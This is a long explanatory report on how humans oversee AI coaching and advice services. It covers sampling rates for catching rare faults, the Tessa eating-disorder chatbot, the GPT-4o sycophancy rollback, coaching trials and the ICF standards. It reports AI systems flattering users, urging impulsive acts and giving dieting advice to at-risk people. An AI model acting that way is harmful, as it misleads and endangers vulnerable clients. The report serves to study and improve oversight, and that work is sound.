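The coach who reads logs on Fridays cannot stop a faulty reply from reaching a client. Clients keep receiving such replies until she notices the fault, traces its cause and changes the AI. How much she helps them depends on how long this takes and how much of the fault the change removes. Most research on oversight consists of short laboratory experiments, which provide little evidence about months of routine review. The three-month study of university tutors by Faas and colleagues is an exception.

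### Eight tutors and their weekly logs

The eight tutors were advanced computing students who also taught weekly classes and graded homework. Each had to read at least five conversations a week, or 40 across the group. The 159 students had 2,493 interactions with the AI learning assistant (ALA) over the semester, or about 200 a week, so the required minimum covered about a fifth of them.

A researcher observed the tutors' 12 weekly meetings without taking part. After six and twelve weeks, the tutors held an hour-long workshop where they wrote down their experiences, sorted them into themes and discussed them. They also filled in four questionnaires. The researchers compared the results with five features they expect of good oversight work: it should be stimulating, give people a sense of mastery, leave them autonomy, connect them with others and make tolerable demands.

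The tutors had enough freedom and could manage the workload, but they found the work repetitive. One called it "like a chore", and another eventually didn't want to read any more. They mentioned the work less and less in their weekly meetings. Several enjoyed learning from ALA's answers, but Faas and colleagues warn that overseers who learn from an AI may become less able to judge it independently.

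The tutors also didn't know what to aim for, because nobody had decided how ALA should behave. One tutor realised that they had treated something as a problem in one chat and taken the opposite view in another. Faas and colleagues argue that better software cannot solve this, because someone in charge has to choose a standard. The coaching service could have the same problem. If one reviewer objects to replies that urge clients to confront their managers and another objects to replies that don't, no instruction will satisfy both, and the director will have to choose.

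The tutors' biggest worry was whether their feedback changed anything. Seven of the eight raised this in the first workshop and all eight in the second. They had good reason to worry, because the feedback was used only once, in week nine, to rewrite ALA's instructions so that they called for shorter explanations of context and hints that gave away less. If a tutor had noticed in the first week that the hints revealed too much, students would have kept getting such hints for another two months. The lecturer's caution was still reasonable, since acting on such inconsistent feedback could have made ALA worse.

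### Six changes in week nine

The rewritten instructions were one of six changes that the researchers introduced together, after analysing the first workshop.

| Change | What it offered the tutors | How it went |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation filter | A choice of which chats to review, for example by length | Popular, because it gave them control and some variety |
| Peer sharing | A page where they could post a chat with a comment for other tutors | Popular, because it created a sense of community |
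| Feedback inbox | Comments on the quality of their own feedback | Welcome, but they wanted comments more often |
| Save for later | A way to mark chats and return to them | Little discussed; one tutor used it to collect cases to talk over with colleagues |
| Student messaging | A way to write to the student about a mistake | Mixed; students could not reply, and one tutor used it to address ALA instead |
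| New AI instructions | A chance to see ALA change in response to their feedback | Welcome, but one revision did not end their doubts |

Student messaging was the only change that could help students who had already received a bad answer. The coaching company would need a similar way to warn clients its AI had told to confront their managers.

After the changes, seven of the eight tutors rated their sense of mastery higher, and the eighth's rating did not change. But all except one rated their connection with other people the same or lower, although they had praised the sharing page. Faas and colleagues suspect that the page made them notice how little contact the work usually offered.

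A study of eight tutors on one course can reveal problems that can arise in this kind of work, but not how common they are. It also cannot separate the effects of the six changes, because the tutors received them all at once and used them for only about three weeks, at the end of a semester when their other work was probably increasing. The study did not measure what share of ALA's faults the tutors found, or whether the new instructions improved students' learning. *Keeping an Eye on AI* judges oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. The tutor study did not measure this, so it does not show whether the oversight was effective by that standard.

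### How long a fault stays out of the sample

Even an attentive reviewer can only find a fault that turns up in her sample. Suppose a fault occurs in a share *p* of conversations. The chance that a randomly chosen conversation is free of it is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* such conversations are all free of it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of seeing the fault at least once is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

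If a fault occurs in 1% of conversations and reviewers read 40 a week, they have a 33% chance of seeing it in any given week. On average they would first see it after about three weeks, but there is a 30% chance that they still wouldn't have seen it by then. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, they would have to read 299 conversations, which would take seven and a half weeks. Rarer faults take proportionally longer, so a fault that occurs in 0.1% of conversations would require reading 2,995, which would take almost a year and a half.

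In the coaching service, 1% of all replies are faulty, but most individual faults are rarer than that. The bad advice about managers appeared in six replies out of 2,000, or 0.3%. A random weekly sample of 40 replies would include at least one of the six only 11% of the time, so reviewers would take nearly nine weeks on average to see the fault.

Reviewers may also read a faulty reply and think it is fine, as the physicians in the heart-sound trial often did. If they recognise the 1% fault in only 60% of the conversations that contain it, the average wait rises from three weeks to almost five. They may then treat the first case as an accident and wait for a second before they look for a cause.

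The formula holds only if the reviewers choose conversations at random. Tutors could use their new filter to select long chats every week and never see a fault that occurred only in short ones. Students could also refuse to let tutors see their conversations, and those who refused may have used ALA differently from the rest.

A filter can help reviewers who know what they are looking for. When the coach drew 50 replies at random from the 150 about conflicts with managers, she had a 92% chance of including at least one of the six faulty ones. If she had drawn 50 from all 2,000 of the week's replies, the chance would have been 14%. She still needs to review some random conversations, because she can't search for faults she hasn't thought of.

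Complaints are even harder to interpret, because they depend on what clients notice and choose to report. A client may complain about a rude reply but thank the AI for telling him that his manager is entirely to blame. If 500 clients use the service in a month and none complains, the company cannot count their conversations as checked.

### Eight faulty replies a week, or twenty and then four

Suppose the coaching service sends its replies without approval, and its reviewers find and repair a fault after three weeks. The repair removes four-fifths of faulty replies, so clients receive 20 a week for the first three weeks and four a week after that. If the service instead uses an approver who catches 60% of faulty replies, clients receive eight a week from the start.

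After three weeks, process review has let through 60 faulty replies and case review 24. After 12 weeks, both have let through 96. By the end of a year, the totals are 256 for process review and 416 for case review. In general, the totals become equal after

*rd* / (*r* − *c*) weeks,

where *d* is the number of weeks before the repair, *r* the share of faulty replies that the repair removes and *c* the approver's catch rate. If the repair removes no larger a share than the approver catches, process review never draws level. The table changes one assumption at a time.

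| Assumption | Weeks until the totals are equal |
|---|---|
| Repair after 3 weeks removes 80%; approver catches 60% | 12 |
| Repair comes after 8 weeks, as with ALA | 32 |
| Repair removes 65% | 39 |
| Repair removes 50% | Never |
| Approver catches 20% | 4 |
| Approver catches 75% | 48 |

All of these figures are based on the assumption that a single repair can remove most of the faults, which makes process review look better than it is. In the earlier example, the instruction about managers accounted for at most six of the 20 faulty replies. If the 20 instead had five equally common causes, and the coach eliminated one every three weeks until only one was left, process review would take 30 weeks to catch up.

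The AI may also change in the meantime. If the provider released a new version every ten weeks, each with new faults, process review would let through 88 faulty replies per version and case review would let through 80. But the approver would still need 33 hours a week, while a reviewer who reads a few dozen conversations would need far less time.

The company could also combine the two arrangements. An approver sees every reply, so she could notice common faults in the first week if somebody looked for patterns in what she rejected. If she checked every reply before it went out for the first three weeks, and the company sent replies directly once the repair was in place, clients would receive 60 faulty replies over 12 weeks, compared with 96 under either arrangement alone.

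### When one reply can do irreversible harm

These totals give a useless tip about sleep the same weight as advice that leads someone to lose her job. The comparison changes if a fault is both rare and serious. Suppose one reply in 10,000 tells an employee who has hinted at suicide that a weekend off will help. At 2,000 replies a week, this happens about once every five weeks. A weekly random sample of 40 has a 0.4% chance of including such a reply, so reviewers would take almost five years on average to see one. By then, about 50 clients would have received one.

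An approver who catches 60% of these replies is better than the weekly sample because she protects most of those clients from the first day. But she would still let through about four replies a year, and no company should accept that either. The company would do better to set a rule in advance that passes any hint of suicide to a human coach before the AI answers. It can test the rule by writing several hundred invented messages with such hints and checking which ones the AI answers itself. If it waits for real messages, it will find the gaps only after the AI has answered clients who were in danger.

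Developers use the same approach for rare faults. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages to ChatGPT contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. Because such conversations are rare, the company supplements measurements of real use by testing its models on difficult conversations that it selects in advance.

### Tessa, the eating-disorder chatbot

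Tessa, a chatbot for people at risk of an eating disorder, shows how a service can lose the benefits of good process review. University researchers wrote its answers in advance, and software chose which one to send. The developers report in *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) that seven reviewers read Tessa's conversations every month from December 2019 to May 2020. They reviewed more than 150,000 messages in no more than 60 hours in total.

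The reviewers found that Tessa sometimes praised dangerous statements. When it asked for a small healthy eating goal and a user wrote "Don't eat", Tessa congratulated the user on their hard work. The team changed the reply to thank the user for thinking about the question, which no longer praised the plan but still didn't address it. From March 2020 the reviewers found only minor errors. But repairs can create new faults, and after one change to Tessa's reminders, users who tried to unsubscribe kept getting messages. Chan and colleagues therefore recommended that reviewers keep reading transcripts even after a chatbot is finished, in case a later change causes problems.

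The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, put the chatbot Tessa on its website in February 2022. Later that year Cass, the company that ran Tessa, added generative AI, which could compose new answers. According to The Wall Street Journal's *How a Chatbot Went Rogue* (2023), NEDA thought Tessa was still using only the original scripts. Cass said its contract allowed the upgrade, but NEDA said it had never authorised it.

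The charity had an early warning in October 2022, when the head of another eating-disorder organisation sent it screenshots in which Tessa told her to avoid "unhealthy" snacks, as WYSU's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) reports. Someone quickly removed the wording. Cass said that it came from a script, but one of the original researchers denied that her team had written it. Early in 2023 Cass corrected another answer, which came from the generative feature. The company told The Wall Street Journal that it could fix reported flaws in less than an hour. But these repairs changed only single answers and left the generative feature running. If someone at NEDA had asked why Tessa was giving advice that its authors did not recognise, the charity might have discovered the upgrade months earlier.

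In March 2023 NEDA told staff that it would close its telephone helpline and direct people to Tessa and other resources. The helpline workers' union warned publicly on 26 May that this would endanger people seeking help, according to the timeline in *Preventing Another Tessa* (2025). Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had had an eating disorder, tested the chatbot, and it advised her to cut calories and weigh herself regularly. NEDA took Tessa offline on 30 May, less than 24 hours after she sent it screenshots. NEDA could evidently stop the chatbot quickly, but it relied on an outsider to find the fault.

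Cass later found about 25 unhealthy messages among the 25,000 that people exchanged with Tessa over that holiday weekend, according to The Wall Street Journal's *A Chatbot Was Designed to Help Prevent Eating Disorders* (2023). At that 0.1% rate, a reviewer who read 40 random messages would have had about a 4% chance of seeing one. But many visitors that weekend were testing the chatbot with questions about weight loss, so the rate is weak evidence of what ordinary users received.

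NEDA's chief executive said the charity had seen nothing like this among the 5,289 people who had used Tessa, according to a report collected by the AI Incident Database. This is weak evidence that the earlier conversations were safe, because someone at risk of an eating disorder may welcome a diet plan and have no reason to report it. NEDA had also received the complaint about snacks seven months earlier.

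A specialist who had to approve each new answer would probably have rejected a calorie target, but no small team could have approved thousands of answers in a weekend. The original safeguard needed less work, because experts wrote and checked the answers once, before anyone used them. The upgrade removed that safeguard without NEDA's knowledge. If the charity had known, a few dozen test questions about dieting might have exposed the problem, since Maxwell and other testers soon received similar advice. A deployer's contract should therefore require the provider to announce every change in advance and allow time to test it.

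### The update that made ChatGPT flatter its users

In April 2025, OpenAI introduced and repaired a fault in ChatGPT within five days, whereas ALA's instructions changed only in week nine. An update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, had made it sycophantic, so it tried to please users when it should have been frank. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and recognised the problem by Sunday. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

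GPT‑4o's excessive flattery was easier to repair partly because ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and reports of the problem were widespread.

A fault this common shows up almost at once. If it affects one conversation in five, a random sample of ten has an 89% chance of including it. OpenAI could also go back to an earlier version, but that only fixes faults that an update introduced. If the coaching company's instruction had been there from the start, going back to an earlier version would not have removed the bad advice about managers.

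But the checks before release had failed. The update did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and sided with the users. It had also begun to train the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this probably made the problem worse, because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. Afterwards it promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when the ratings are good. This is OpenAI's own account, and it doesn't include how many people acted on the bad advice.

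A rollback can remove a new fault completely, but most repairs only make a fault less frequent. OpenAI estimates that a later update to GPT-5 reduced undesirable replies in mental health conversations by 65% to 80%. Clinicians who compared the new model with the older GPT-4o on difficult conversations found a smaller reduction, of 39% to 52%.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports a repair that began with a random sample of a million conversations with its AI, Claude. Software identified about 38,000 in which people wanted personal guidance, and judged Claude sycophantic in 9% of these and in 25% of those about relationships. Claude gave in more often when users pushed back, so Anthropic built training exercises around that situation. The next model, Claude Opus 4.7, was sycophantic half as often as its predecessor in relationship advice. Anthropic does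 not claim the exercises caused the improvement, because much else had changed between the two models.

On the coaching service's figures, a repair that removes only half of the faults would never stop as many as an approver who catches 60%. The reviewers would have to repeat the cycle, and a second repair that halved the remaining faults would bring the total reduction to 75%. But these percentages depend on who decides what a fault is. The clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time, and the tutors' judgements of ALA were also inconsistent. Until the coaching company decides what a good reply looks like, its reviewers cannot tell whether a repair has removed half of the faults or four-fifths.

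## Whether coaching and advisory clients need a human in the conversation

Some coaches object that an AI's reply is never coaching, however well a company defines a good reply, because the client needs another person to think with. An approval queue or a Friday review would not satisfy them, because the client never talks to the coach who checks the replies.

### Talking, approving and supervising

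In a coaching or advice service, a human can talk with the client, approve the advice before the client receives it, or supervise the service by studying many conversations and changing how the AI works. People who ask for a "human in the loop" may want any of these. Caddy provides the first two.

A service can also have a person talk with clients, approve replies or supervise the service without doing the other two. A call-centre worker who has to read the AI's answer from her screen talks with the client but doesn't approve the answer, and her employer may never study the calls. The coach in the invented service can approve replies all day without meeting a client, much like the tutors who checked LearnLM's messages. When she reads logs on Fridays, she supervises the service without talking to clients or approving replies.

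Clients benefit from these jobs in different ways. An employee who feels alone with a problem will not feel less alone because someone he doesn't know about approves the AI's answers. A friendly call-centre worker may make him feel better, but she cannot protect him from a wrong answer on her screen.

### Bachkirova's argument that an AI cannot be a coach

In *Why Coaching Needs Real Intelligence, Not Artificial Intelligence*, Bachkirova (2024) argues that a stand-alone AI cannot provide a service equivalent to human coaching. She writes about organisational coaching, in which an employer pays for a coach to work with an employee. In earlier work, she and a co-author proposed six essential characteristics of such coaching and concluded that AI has none of them. They would call what AI offers "digitally assisted self-coaching". She accepts AI as a supplement to human coaching and compares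 it to a reflective diary.

Bachkirova argues that a coach needs a body because people take in a situation as a whole through their senses and emotions before they analyse it, and this is how a coach notices patterns. She adds that a coach has to judge which problems are worth solving, and that an AI has no desires or dignity of its own on which to base that judgement. She also argues that people develop their thoughts in dialogue with someone who sees things differently, and that an AI only imitates such a person. She concedes that being human is not enough to make someone a good coach, but she considers it necessary.

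Suppose the bullied man asks a human coach for help managing his time. She may hear that he is frightened and ask what happens when he misses a deadline. If he then describes his manager's threats, they can decide together that time management is not his real problem. An AI that only helps him plan his week does what he asked but leaves the bullying unaddressed.

Part of Bachkirova's argument is about how coaching is defined. If coaching is by definition something that happens between people, no trial could show that an AI is a coach, though clients might still benefit from using one. She also claims that clients want someone to understand them in their particular circumstances. A client may want this for its own sake, whether or not it helps them reach a goal.

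Her claims about what AI can't do are easier to test, and some of her evidence is out of date. She cites a 2023 remark by the philosopher Luciano Floridi that AI cannot solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out bots. In 2024, researchers at ETH Zurich reported that their AI could solve all the image puzzles in a widely used Google system. This doesn't affect her point about a shared human life, but it is a reason to test how well AI can coach instead of assuming its limits.

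She also worries about who controls the service. A human coach negotiates an agreement that protects the employee's confidences from the employer who pays. Without that coach, Bachkirova expects the agreement to reflect only what the organisation wants. Terblanche (2020), who proposed a framework for designing AI coaches, considers employer access to the conversations potentially unethical. Adding an approver or a reviewer could make this worse, because another person employed by the company would read what the employee wrote about his manager.

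### Students with a human coach or a chatbot

The best results for AI coaching come from Terblanche, Molyn and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing artificial intelligence and human coaching goal attainment efficacy*. They compared two trials with undergraduates at a British business school. In the first, which began in 2017, they randomly assigned 210 students to a human coach or a control group. In the second, from 2019, they assigned 268 students to a chatbot called Vici or another control group.

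The human coaches held six monthly one-hour sessions by Skype and could use them as they and the student wished. Vici followed a script whose only purpose was to help students reach their goals. It asked why a goal mattered and whether it was realistic, helped the student plan actions, and later asked about progress and obstacles. Students could write to it whenever they liked.

Each student chose two goals, such as an average mark of 75%, and rated their success and the difficulty of the goals eight times over ten months. The researchers multiplied success by difficulty and averaged the result over both goals.

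| Group | Students analysed | Score at the start | After six months | Three months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human coach | 94 | 27.7 | 41.3 | 41.2 |
| First control group | 85 | 26.0 | 33.5 | 37.7 |
| Vici | 75 | 26.1 | 39.4 | 41.1 |
| Second control group | 73 | 27.2 | 34.6 | 35.0 |

After six months, both coached groups were significantly ahead of both control groups and did not differ significantly from each other. But the comparison between the human coaches and Vici was not randomised, and the trials took place two years apart. The last column also gives Vici an advantage, because students could keep using it after the human coaching had ended.

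The analysis covers only students who completed all eight surveys, which includes 90% of those assigned to a human coach but only 56% of those assigned to Vici. Students who found Vici useless may have stopped answering. But the second control group lost a similar share of students to the Vici group, so the missing students are a bigger problem for comparing Vici with human coaches than for comparing it with no coach.

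Terblanche and colleagues suggest that Vici did well because it always prompted students to report their progress. Students who used it more also improved more, but that may be because keen students wrote to it more often. The result supports using a chatbot for a narrow, repetitive part of coaching, but provides little evidence that a chatbot would have identified the bullied man's real problem.

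### Managers with a human coach or a chatbot

A trial with managers, published in February 2026, was less favourable to AI. *A randomised controlled comparison of the effectiveness of human and AI chatbot* (de Haan, Terblanche and Nowack, 2026) randomly divided 114 leaders, nearly all from one international education company, into three groups. In May 2024, 38 were offered four weekly one-hour video sessions with an accredited coach, and 37 were offered the same amount of time with a chatbot on WhatsApp. The other 39 waited a month for a human coach. The chatbot followed a script but used generative AI to fit its questions to the conversation.

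At the end of the month, people with a human coach rated their success on their first goal at 65% on average, compared with 55% for the chatbot group and 50% for the waiting list. For the second goal, the figures were 65%, 52% and 46%. Only the human-coached group did significantly better than the waiting list. It also reported less stress, while the chatbot group's stress was no lower than the waiting list's.

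One reason may be that many people barely used the chatbot. Twelve of the 37 people offered it never started, and four of these asked for a human coach instead. Only one of the 38 people offered a human coach did not take up the offer. People had about five chatbot sessions averaging 18 minutes each, less than an hour and a half in total.

The researchers persuaded everyone to complete the questionnaires, including people who had dropped out, so they could analyse the results with and without the dropouts. Among the 25 people who used the chatbot, success on the first goal averaged 60%, still not significantly above the waiting list's 49%. But the researchers had calculated that they needed 34 people per group to detect a fairly large effect, so they could easily have missed a moderate one. They also compared each kind of coaching only with the waiting list, not with the other kind. The trial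 is therefore good evidence that human coaching helped, but weak evidence that the chatbot had no effect.

It also cannot isolate the effect of the coach being human. The human coaches had faces and voices, and they expected the client to appear at a fixed time. People in the chatbot group had only text, and they knew colleagues had a human coach. In Barger (2025), *Artificial intelligence vs. human coaches*, students had a one-hour session with either a human coach or what seemed to be an AI avatar. A human coach was speaking through the avatar with an altered voice. According to de Haan and colleagues, believing that the coach was an AI made no difference to how effective the coaching was.

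Barger's result suggests that clients can benefit from a coach they believe is a machine, provided the coach says the right things. A human was still choosing the words, so the result does not refute Bachkirova's view that a machine cannot do the coach's job. It does make it less likely that disappointment at getting "only" an AI explains the outcome of the managers' trial, although a one-hour session may be too short for disappointment to matter.

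The managers also rated their working alliance, meaning the trust and agreement between coach and client. The average score was 67 with a human coach and 40 with the chatbot, or 43 excluding those who never used it. People on the waiting list, who had no coach, scored 35, though de Haan and colleagues point out that their answers mean little. The gap between the two coached groups fits Bachkirova's claim that a relationship was missing.

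Both trials used old chatbots. Vici contained no generative AI, and the managers' chatbot dates from spring 2024. A newer AI that remembers what the client said and speaks aloud might do better. Terblanche helped run both trials and is affiliated with Vici's website, which is some reason for caution about the first result and makes the unfavourable second result more credible.

### When the client wants to practise

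The evidence looks better for learning a specific skill. *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026) tested an AI coach that gave people personalised feedback on how they responded to someone's troubles. Their performance rose by 0.98 standard deviations, compared with 0.55 for people who watched a video lesson and 1.26 for those who had both. The feedback helped people acknowledge the other person's feelings and encourage them to say more. The study had no human coach for comparison, but people evidently learned from practising without one.

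A handbook can also work better than an AI coach in some ways. *Does AI Coaching Prepare us for Workplace Negotiations?* (2025) gave 267 people either ChatGPT, a handbook or Trucey, a purpose-built AI coach. Trucey reduced their fear of negotiating, but people found the handbook easier to use and felt more capable after reading it. In interviews, participants liked being able to rehearse with an AI at any time, but some found its advice long-winded and scattered. A company preparing employees for a pay talk might give them the handbook first and then let them rehearse with the AI.

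Whether an AI coach is worth offering also depends on what the client would otherwise have. Terblanche and colleagues report that organisational coaching in Africa costs about $100 a session on average, and that fewer than 2,000 of the International Coaching Federation's more than 40,000 coaches work there. They hope AI will "democratize" coaching. Bachkirova calls the idea disingenuous because she expects powerful people to keep their human coaches while everyone else gets a poor substitute.

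They are making different comparisons. For an employee who would never have had a coach, the right comparison is with the control group. The students who used Vici did better than the control group, but the managers who used a chatbot did not clearly do so. If a company replaces an employee's coach with an AI, the right comparison is with the human-coached group. Bachkirova's warning is most convincing in this second case, which is close to what happened when NEDA decided to close its helpline and direct people to Tessa.

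### An AI assessed as a human coach

In *Getting better all the time*, Passmore, Tee and Rutschmann (2025) judged an AI by how it coached rather than by what its clients achieved. They used the competencies of the International Coaching Federation (ICF), a professional body that awards coaches credentials at Associate, Professional and Master level. Alpina, a text-based AI coach built on GPT-4 Turbo, held one session each with managers from three technology and engineering organisations. Four experienced ICF assessors then marked the transcripts as they would a human coach's.

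Alpina reached at least the Associate level on all eight competencies. The assessors placed it at the Professional level for agreeing with the client on the aim of the session, which it did best, and for building trust, though one of them found some of its expressions of empathy mechanistic. It produced about half of the words in a conversation, whereas ICF expects a coach to do about a fifth of the talking. It left no pauses for thought, did not ask at the right times whether the client's aim had changed, and never came up with a metaphor of its own.

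The assessors saw only a favourable selection of sessions. Of the 43 managers who volunteered, 27 saved their conversations, and the researchers excluded ten of these as too short or unfocused. Managers who disliked Alpina may have been more likely to stop early or delete the conversation. The study had no transcripts of human coaching for comparison, and all three authors have ties to companies in coaching or AI training.

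More importantly, a coach can show the right behaviours without helping anyone. When a client said he was standing in fog, Alpina replied that he seemed to feel uncertain, which counts as listening but may have told him nothing new. No client mentioned self-harm or a similar danger, so the study could not test how Alpina would respond to one. Passmore and colleagues themselves call for trials that compare AI with human coaches. The managers' trial made that comparison with a different chatbot, and its results suggest that good marks for technique are a poor substitute for measuring outcomes.

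### What the International Coaching Federation asks of AI coaches

ICF does not share Bachkirova's view that an AI cannot coach. Its *Artificial Intelligence Coaching Framework and Standards* (2024) sets basic requirements for AI coaching systems and advanced versions of many of those requirements. Most requirements about the human's role concern what the client knows and where else she can get help.

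| Subject | Basic requirement | Advanced requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Tell the client before coaching starts that the coach is not human | Repeat this at least once in every session |
| Limits | State what the system cannot do before coaching starts | Repeat the limits whenever they become relevant |
| Human coach | Explain how to find one | Let the client book one or reach one on demand |
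| Mental health | Warn that the system is not meant for it and say where to get help | Also look for signs of risk and, if there are any, tell the client about the system's limits |

A link to a directory of coaches might meet the basic requirement for access to a human. Even the advanced requirement on mental health only obliges the AI to tell the client about its limits, and doesn't require it to alert anyone. If an employee hinted at suicide, the AI could meet that requirement by giving a warning and a telephone number, without any human at the company learning of the danger. The invented service is stricter, because it requires a human coach to take over such conversations.

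The standards also require a client's agreement to AI coaching to state that "a human will not be involved". This is accurate when the AI works alone, but it would mislead employees at the invented company, where a coach approves replies or reads logs. The company would have to tell employees who reads their conversations and what those readers can do. ICF separately asks providers to document who has access to clients' data, and recommends that a committee of coaching experts monitor how well the service works.

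Providers can certify their own systems and choose which requirements they claim to meet, so a buyer learns little from a general claim to follow ICF's standards. Buyers should ask which requirements the provider claims to meet and what evidence it has. ICF wrote the standards with coaches and AI coaching developers, including Terblanche, so the people who know the technology best also had an interest in workable rules.

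More recently, ICF's *Coaching + AI* distinguishes coach-led, hybrid and AI-led models. Going by the names, a human coach leads the conversations in the first and may use AI for notes or exercises between sessions, the coach and the AI share the coaching in the second, and the AI talks with the client in the third. The models describe who talks, but a company that chooses one still has to decide who approves replies and who supervises. An AI-led service could have a person approve every reply or nobody at all. The trials of students and managers tested only the two extremes, so they provide no evidence on the hybrid model.

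### Who can stop the advice in medicine, therapy and finance

In some services, the client can talk with an AI while a human still controls the advice. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google researchers tested this with guardrailed AMIE, a version of their medical AI. The AI interviews the patient by text but may not give individual medical advice. It then sends a summary, a proposed diagnosis and a plan to a physician, who can edit them and must authorise the advice before the patient receives it.

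The researchers compared the AI with nurse practitioners, physician assistants and physicians who conducted interviews under the same restrictions. Across 60 scenarios with actors as patients, the AI gathered better information, proposed better plans and led to better decisions after a physician's review. The researchers warn that they probably underestimated the clinicians, who do not usually work this way. Since a physician reviewed the advice in every group, the study is stronger evidence about who should conduct the interview than about what the physician's review adds.

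Therabot, an AI therapist from Dartmouth College, had no such gate. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and colleagues (2025) assigned 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder, or at high risk of one, to Therabot or a waiting list. After four weeks, depression symptoms had fallen by an average of 51% among Therabot users with depression. Unlike the managers with their chatbot, users rated their alliance with Therabot about as highly as patients usually rate theirs with human therapists.

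Staff read Therabot's messages after it sent them. They stepped in 15 times because of concerns about a user's safety and 13 times to correct an unsuitable reply, such as medical advice. Users had already received those 13 replies, so staff could limit the damage but not prevent it. The trial had no unsupervised group, so its good results apply only to an AI supervised by clinicians, and a company selling the AI alone could not promise the same results.

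Regulators of automated financial advice concentrate on supervision. Under EU investment rules, a firm remains fully responsible for whether its advice suits the client, even if software produces it. The European Securities and Markets Authority's *Guidelines on certain aspects of the MiFID II suitability requirements* (2023) say the firm should test and monitor its algorithms, have staff who review the advice, and suspend the service if an error could make the advice unsuitable. The firm should also tell clients how far humans are involved and whether they can ask to deal with a person. In its guide to digital advice, the Australian regulator similarly expects firms to have people who understand the algorithm and people who can review its advice. Neither regulator generally requires a human to approve each recommendation.

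| Service | What a human can stop | When |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrailed AMIE | The diagnosis and treatment plan, but not the AI's questions during the interview | Before the patient receives them |
| Therabot | Further harm, by correcting a reply or contacting the user | After the user has received the reply |
| Automated investment advice in the EU | The algorithm or the whole service | Once monitoring has revealed an error, by which time clients may have acted on it |

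Medicine suits the first design because the interview and the advice are easy to separate. An AI coach could work similarly if it asked questions freely but sent any plan of action to a human coach for approval. Suppose the 2,000 weekly replies belong to 200 conversations, each ending with one plan. At five minutes per plan, the coach would need less than 17 hours a week, half the time she now spends on replies, and could read most of each conversation. The woman on probation would not have received a plan to confront her manager until the coach had considered the risk.

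But a coach's questions can also be advice. "What is stopping you from telling him today?" doesn't offer a plan, but it might lead the woman to go straight to her manager's office. The AI would need firm limits on such questions, and somebody would have to read conversations afterwards to check whether it kept to them.

### A trial that separates the three jobs

In these studies, whether clients take part at all depends most clearly on having a human in the conversation. A third of the managers never used the chatbot, while nearly all of those offered a human coach accepted. Progress on goals may also depend on having a human, at least for busy managers, but students made progress with a scripted chatbot, and people improved at empathic communication with automated feedback. Talking with a human is itself the benefit for a client who wants another person to understand him.

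Human approval and supervision can only help clients who open the app. Approval matters most when a single piece of advice can do lasting harm or a professional must answer for it, and supervision matters most when faults recur.

No trial described here varied all three jobs. Such a trial could randomly assign the clients at each of several companies to four groups. Half of the clients would talk with a human coach who uses the AI's suggestions, and half would talk with the AI. Within each half, a second coach would approve the AI's suggestions or replies for one group but not the other. Process review would have to vary by company, because a new instruction changes the AI for everyone who uses it. Each company would run its own copy of the AI, and randomly chosen companies would have a reviewer who could change their copy.

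The researchers would measure how many clients took part, how much progress they had made on their goals after six months, and how long they waited for replies. They would count everyone they had assigned to a group, including those who never started. Independent experts would judge a sample of the advice without knowing which group it came from.

A study of about 200 clients could detect a difference in progress of 0.4 standard deviations between talking with a human and talking with an AI, which is roughly the gap in the managers' trial. Faulty advice is harder to study because it is rare. Experts would have to read about 3,000 replies from each service to distinguish one in which 1% of replies are faulty from one in which an approver has reduced this to 0.4%, and more if faults cluster in the same conversations. Measuring the effect of process review would require even more companies,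 because each company counts as little more than one observation.

Such a trial could also show why a human in the conversation helps. If clients who actually used the AI did as well as those with a human coach, the main benefit of the human might be that people keep their appointments. The company could then test whether a ten-minute call from a coach each week keeps employees using the AI, which would cost far less than an hour of coaching.

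## What critical thinking overseers need and what preserves it

A weekly call might keep employees using an AI coach, but the people who approve its replies or read its logs have to stay engaged too. For them, critical thinking means asking questions whose answers could change what they do with a reply or the instructions behind it, rather than being suspicious of machines in general.

### A client who asks whether to resign

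Suppose an employee tells the AI coach that her new manager has taken away two of her projects. She says she can't face another winter like the last one and asks whether she should resign. The AI drafts a confident plan in which she hands in her notice on Friday, keeps the letter to two sentences and contacts ten former colleagues during her notice period. It adds that she can expect a new job within three months.

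The coach who has to approve the AI's draft first asks whether it is right for this client, an employee who asked whether she should resign. The draft gives her a plan for resigning. That might suit someone who had already decided to leave, but nothing in her message suggests that she has.

Next, the coach asks what information the AI was missing. It had nothing about the employee's savings, her contract or whether anyone else depends on her salary, and no explanation of what she meant by not being able to face another winter. She may be tired of the job, or she may be seriously depressed, in which case a human coach should take over at once.

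Finally, the coach asks what would show that the answer is wrong. If the employee's right to stay in the country depends on her job, or if she is two months short of qualifying for parental pay, resigning on Friday could harm her seriously. The coach should also check the promise of a new job within three months and delete it if she can find no basis for it, however assured it sounds. She rejects the plan and asks the employee what would have to change for her to stay in her job, and how long she could manage without a salary.

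The coach who reads logs finds the same draft among 40 conversations about resigning from the past three months. She has different questions:

- **Is the rule right?** The AI's instructions tell it to end every reply with a concrete next step. That helps someone preparing a presentation, but when a client asks whether to do something at all, it pushes the AI towards a plan for doing it.
- **Which clients does the sample miss?** Employees who resigned lost access to the service on their last day, so the logs cannot show whether they regretted it. The company would have to contact them a few months later to find out.
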